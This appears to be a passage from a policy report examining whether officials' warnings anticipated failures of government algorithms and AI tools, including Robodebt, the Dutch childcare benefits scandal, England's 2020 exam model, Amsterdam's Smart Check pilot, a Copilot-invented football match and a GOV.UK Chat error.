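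The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, had perhaps the best chance to end the scheme. When he began an investigation in January 2017, Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false explanation. In April he concluded that the scheme followed the law, and both departments quoted him in its defence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that a deputy secretary at Social Services intentionally misled him. She had earlier passed the warning on, and had emailed her own concerns about averaging in January 2015. The report also concludes that a manager at Human Services intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption.

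### A memo in the Dutch tax office

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people who might be committing fraud. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some of the parents fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

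On 13 March 2017, after a court ruled against the authority, the benefits office's legal specialist wrote a memo about a fraud investigation known as CAF-11. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and advised it to change course and compensate the parents. The office's managers discussed the memo that year, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) quotes a later note in which a colleague wrote that the office had rejected her proposal to stop the case. The authority kept fighting parents in court for years.

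The memo dealt with parents whom the authority had already harmed, and more with how officials had treated them than with the software. It did not forecast how an algorithm would fail, but it came early enough that acting on it could have spared other families. The minister responsible agreed in a letter to parliament that quicker action on the memo could have prevented much misery (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

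The parliamentary inquiry also nearly missed the memo. In July 2020 it asked for documents addressed to ministers or to officials of at least deputy director-general rank. The government told the Tweede Kamer that it had not handed over the memo because the memo had not reached anyone that senior. Parliament received part of it in October 2020 and the whole of it that December, according to the government's letter *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021). Searching by rank was a poor way to find out what the organisation knew, though it made sense for establishing what ministers knew.

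### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to grade and rank their students. A statistical model then chose a set of grades for each school, based largely on its past results, and assigned them by rank. If nobody at a school had recently earned a top grade, its best student in 2020 was unlikely to get one, however good she was. On 13 August the model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. The government abandoned it four days later.

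In June the Royal Statistical Society (2020) told MPs that it was especially concerned about the rankings, which it thought were very uncertain except for the strongest and weakest students. It also complained that Ofqual had published little about its plans. Sir Jon Coles, a former director-general at the education department, thought the model could get hundreds of thousands of results wrong. He raised his doubts with Ofqual in May, June and July. He then wrote and spoke to ministers in July, according to a letter from the Commons Education Committee that UK Parliament published.

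PoliticsHome, citing *The Times*, reports that Coles also told the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, that the model would be only 75% accurate. Ofqual's own analysis later put its accuracy at about 60%, so his estimate was too optimistic. His warning was one of the few in any of these cases that someone could check against the outcome.

Williamson reportedly went ahead because he feared that the alternatives would inflate grades and delay the results. He was right about the inflation. Once teachers' grades replaced the model's, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Rentoul, in *How foreseeable was the A-level and GCSE fiasco, really?*, adds that Williamson had received several warnings but believed he had fixed the problems. Williamson had also seen a similar system collapse in Scotland the week before. By then it was too late to build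 another model, and Coles's advice was much less useful than it had been in May.

On 6 August Ofqual (2020) declined to publish the full method before results day, because students might work out their grades early or wrongly believe that they had. The concern was reasonable, but the decision prevented outsiders from checking the model until after it had caused harm. FE Week's *Ofqual's independence questioned as regulator buried its head in the sand* quotes the committee's chair, who thought Ofqual had been "clearly aware" of the problem for high achievers at weak schools.

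### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid repeating the childcare scandal. Its Smart Check model used 15 characteristics to pick out welfare applications likely to contain errors. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, and its designers left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

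The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021, then used fewer characteristics and dropped age in response to members' comments. But in March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

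The city went ahead with testing and in May 2022 found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. The team gave some past cases less weight, which removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city then tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, according to the City of Amsterdam. This time the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city judged the system neither fair nor effective enough, and in April 2024 the city council agreed to end it, according to Openresearch.amsterdam.

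The Participation Council was right that the city should stop, but its letter is weak evidence that its members can foresee faults. The project's manager thought they would not have accepted any version. If so, they would have objected just as firmly to a model that worked. The three approvals were no better as evidence of foresight, since the model that followed them failed its first bias test.

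The city kept the pilot short, and the team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias couldn't be corrected. Those two decisions protected applicants better than any of the opinions did. The city had also measured its own caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, so it knew what the model had to improve on.

### A football match that never happened

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police produced a report that helped to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The report cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but Microsoft's Copilot had invented that match.

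The chief constable repeatedly told MPs that the force had not used AI, then corrected this in a letter in January 2026, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. By then the home secretary had commissioned an inspection, and an interviewee had told the inspectors about Copilot, Commsrisk reports. The chief constable's acting replacement switched Copilot off until the force had broader policy and guidelines, according to Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*. This suggests that officers had the tool before they had adequate rules for it.

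The force does not seem to have published a risk assessment for Copilot. The closest government document is the 2025 toolkit on hidden risks from the team behind Assist, the chatbot for government communications staff. The toolkit includes the example of the analyst in a hurry.

| The toolkit's example | West Midlands Police |
|---|---|
| An analyst summarises a document with AI | Someone searches for information with Copilot |
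| The analyst checks only for obvious errors | Nobody checks that the match took place |
| The summary goes into a briefing | The match goes into an official report |
| Colleagues cite the briefing | The report supports a ban on the fans |

The resemblance is close, and the police error was easier to catch, because checking a fixture list would have exposed it in a minute. Officials in one part of government had foreseen this kind of mistake, but their work did not help an officer in Birmingham who had probably never heard of it.

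### A wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, allows a fairer comparison because the government published its test results first. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Based on these pilots, the government began to open the chatbot to more people. Accuracy had risen from 76% to 90%, according to The Daily Perspective's *UK's AI chatbot proves smarter but hits a fundamental tech wall* (2026).

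Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a wrong answer that the chatbot reportedly gave despite all this testing. When someone asked whether they would still qualify for a scheme at a certain income, the chatbot replied that no upper limit affected them. People lose their eligibility if they expect an adjusted net income of more than £100,000.

| What the government had provided for | The reported answer |
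|---|---|
| The chatbot uses only published GOV.UK guidance | It left out a limit that applies to the scheme |
| It asks a question when a request is unclear | It did not ask for the income details it needed |
| It links to the guidance so that people can check | A confident answer gives people little reason to check |
| 90% of answers in tests were accurate | An occasional wrong answer is what this figure predicts |

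The government had foreseen wrong answers and quantified them. But an average of 90% does not show which answers are wrong or how much they would harm the people who rely on them. A mistake about an office's opening hours wastes a morning, while a mistake about an income limit could cost a family thousands of pounds.

An outside test had pointed to the same weakness. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British research body, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official sources. Quality varied most on specialised or less common questions, and the chatbots rarely replied that they didn't know. The institute tested general models rather than GOV.UK Chat, which had extra safeguards, but those safeguards failed in this person's case. One reported answer can't show whether the live service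 does better or worse than 90%.

### Sorting the failures

| Failure | Who had described it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt claimed money that people did not owe | Policy officials and lawyers, before launch | Known to staff, not acted on |
| The Dutch authority treated innocent parents as fraudsters | Its legal specialist, during the harm | Known to staff, not acted on |
| England's model marked down strong students at weak schools | The regulator and outside experts, before results day | Listed, but rated below other risks |
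| GOV.UK Chat missed an income limit | Its developers, as an error rate | Listed, but rated low enough to launch |
| Copilot invented a football match | Officials elsewhere in government, in general terms | Listed, but perhaps not by the force |
| Smart Check's bias reversed after the correction | Nobody, as far as published records show | Not listed |

The Amsterdam reversal is the only clear case of a failure that nobody had listed, and it did less harm than most of the others because the trial was small. But such failures are hard to find by this method, because inquiries can publish a memo they find but may say little or nothing when they find none.

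The label "rated low" also covers two different decisions. Williamson weighed one bad outcome against another, and both happened. The government accepted a one-in-ten error rate for its chatbot. That may be sensible if people would otherwise wait a long time on the phone or use a general chatbot that does worse, but it depends on how much harm the errors do.

### Where the warnings stopped

Better elicitation would have helped least with Robodebt, because the department already had the answer in its own analysis, but it might still have brought the warnings together. Human Services did not consult its front-line staff before the launch, and those who calculated debts by hand could probably have explained the problem with averaging easily. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult front-line staff on new programmes and set up a way to review and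 respond to their feedback. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

Most of the officials who objected were in the middle of their organisations. The people above them had promised savings, and bad news tended not to reach the top. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60% of the people Human Services tried to contact did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief for the head of the department but, according to an email, it would not be sent to her. The Royal Commission thought either that she had heard the results in person or that her staff were afraid to deliver them.

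Warnings from senior people were not always acted on either. Coles could speak directly to Williamson, the education secretary, but it made no difference. Stopping the model would have left Williamson without what he considered an acceptable way to award grades. A warning is easier to act on if it comes with an alternative and enough time to carry it out.

The people who warned about Robodebt mostly signed their names, without the anonymity that is supposed to make members of a Delphi panel more candid. In January 2017 the head of Human Services had received concerns from both Taylor and an unnamed whistleblower, and the Royal Commission found that she engaged with neither. The New Daily (2024) reports that a later inquiry found 12 breaches of conduct by her, including a poor response to whistleblower complaints. Macdonald notes that other officials, who gave evidence anonymously, had felt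 silenced. Anonymity would probably have led to more warnings from officials in that department, but there is no sign that the department would have replied to more of them.

A duty to reply looks more promising, and the Royal Commission recommended a version of it for legal advice. Lawyers had left some of the crucial opinions in draft, so nobody had to treat them as final. Departments should now finish a draft within three months or record why they decided not to. An office could apply the same rule to any written warning about an AI tool.

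When the person replying to a warning wants the project to go ahead, someone with no stake in it needs to read both the reply and the original warning. In January 2015, Human Services officials drafted an answer to the legal objections, but it relied on a misreading of the law, and the next version of the proposal did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission recommended attaching the legal advice itself to Cabinet proposals. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker who reports that summaries leave out illnesses could send a copy of the report to the internal auditor, who would also get the manager's reply.

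Offices can also get warnings by testing a tool, without relying on anyone to speak up. In Ontario, an evaluation of 20 AI note-taking tools for doctors found inaccuracies and invented content. HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that, according to the province's auditor general, tools used by doctors get prescriptions wrong and miss important details about mental health. But offices often skip the checks on tools they already have. InnovationAus' *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards* reports that Queensland has required departments to assess AI risks since late 2024, but auditors found that they applied the rules inconsistently, especially to systems already in use.

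### Warnings about systems that worked

These cases were all included because something went wrong or a project collapsed, so they can't show how often a warning turns out to be right. Suppose a government runs 200 algorithms, 10 of them fail badly, and staff had warned about 8 of those 10. How well the warnings predicted failure depends on how many of the other 190 algorithms also attracted warnings.

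| Systems that worked but attracted a warning | All systems with a warning | Share of those that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 190 (10%) | 27 | 30% |
| 114 of 190 (60%) | 122 | 7% |

Before considering any warnings, a given system has a 5% chance of failing. In the first row, a warning means failure is six times as likely, and a manager should probably pause the project. In the second row, a warning barely changes the chance of failure. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how often systems that work also drew warnings, which inquiries don't show because they are held only into systems that fail.

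Hindsight makes the problem worse. The anti-corruption investigation into Robodebt went through thousands of documents and heard from more than 40 witnesses, and a search that thorough would probably find a worried email about almost any large government project. Some of the Robodebt warnings are harder to dismiss because they were specific and officials could have checked them at the time. A finding that 95% of debts are wrong is much stronger evidence than an email about "reputational risk", and few successful schemes are likely to have something similar in their files.

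Some predictions in these cases did not come true. In June 2020 someone commented on a report by the research group FFT Education Datalab that the grading model might lower about 37% of grades at GCSE, the exams that English students take at 16. HEPI's *The exams catastrophe* (2020) calls this the earliest warning of what was to come. But the government dropped the model three days before the GCSE results, and students kept their teachers' grades unless the model's were higher. In Amsterdam, the model was biased against migrants in testing, as feared, but not in the live pilot.

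Neither is a false alarm, since people acted before the harm could happen. A false alarm would be an official's warning about a system that then launched unchanged and worked well for years. There are surely many, but the officials who gave these warnings had no reason to bring them up again.

A government could look for these cases by choosing 20 algorithms at random from those that have run for three years without serious trouble, and searching their files for early warnings as thoroughly as an inquiry would. The researchers should judge how specific each warning was without knowing whether the system had failed, so the files would need to include some from systems that had. If specific warnings turned up in only one or two of the 20, managers would have good reason to stop a project when they receive a specific warning.
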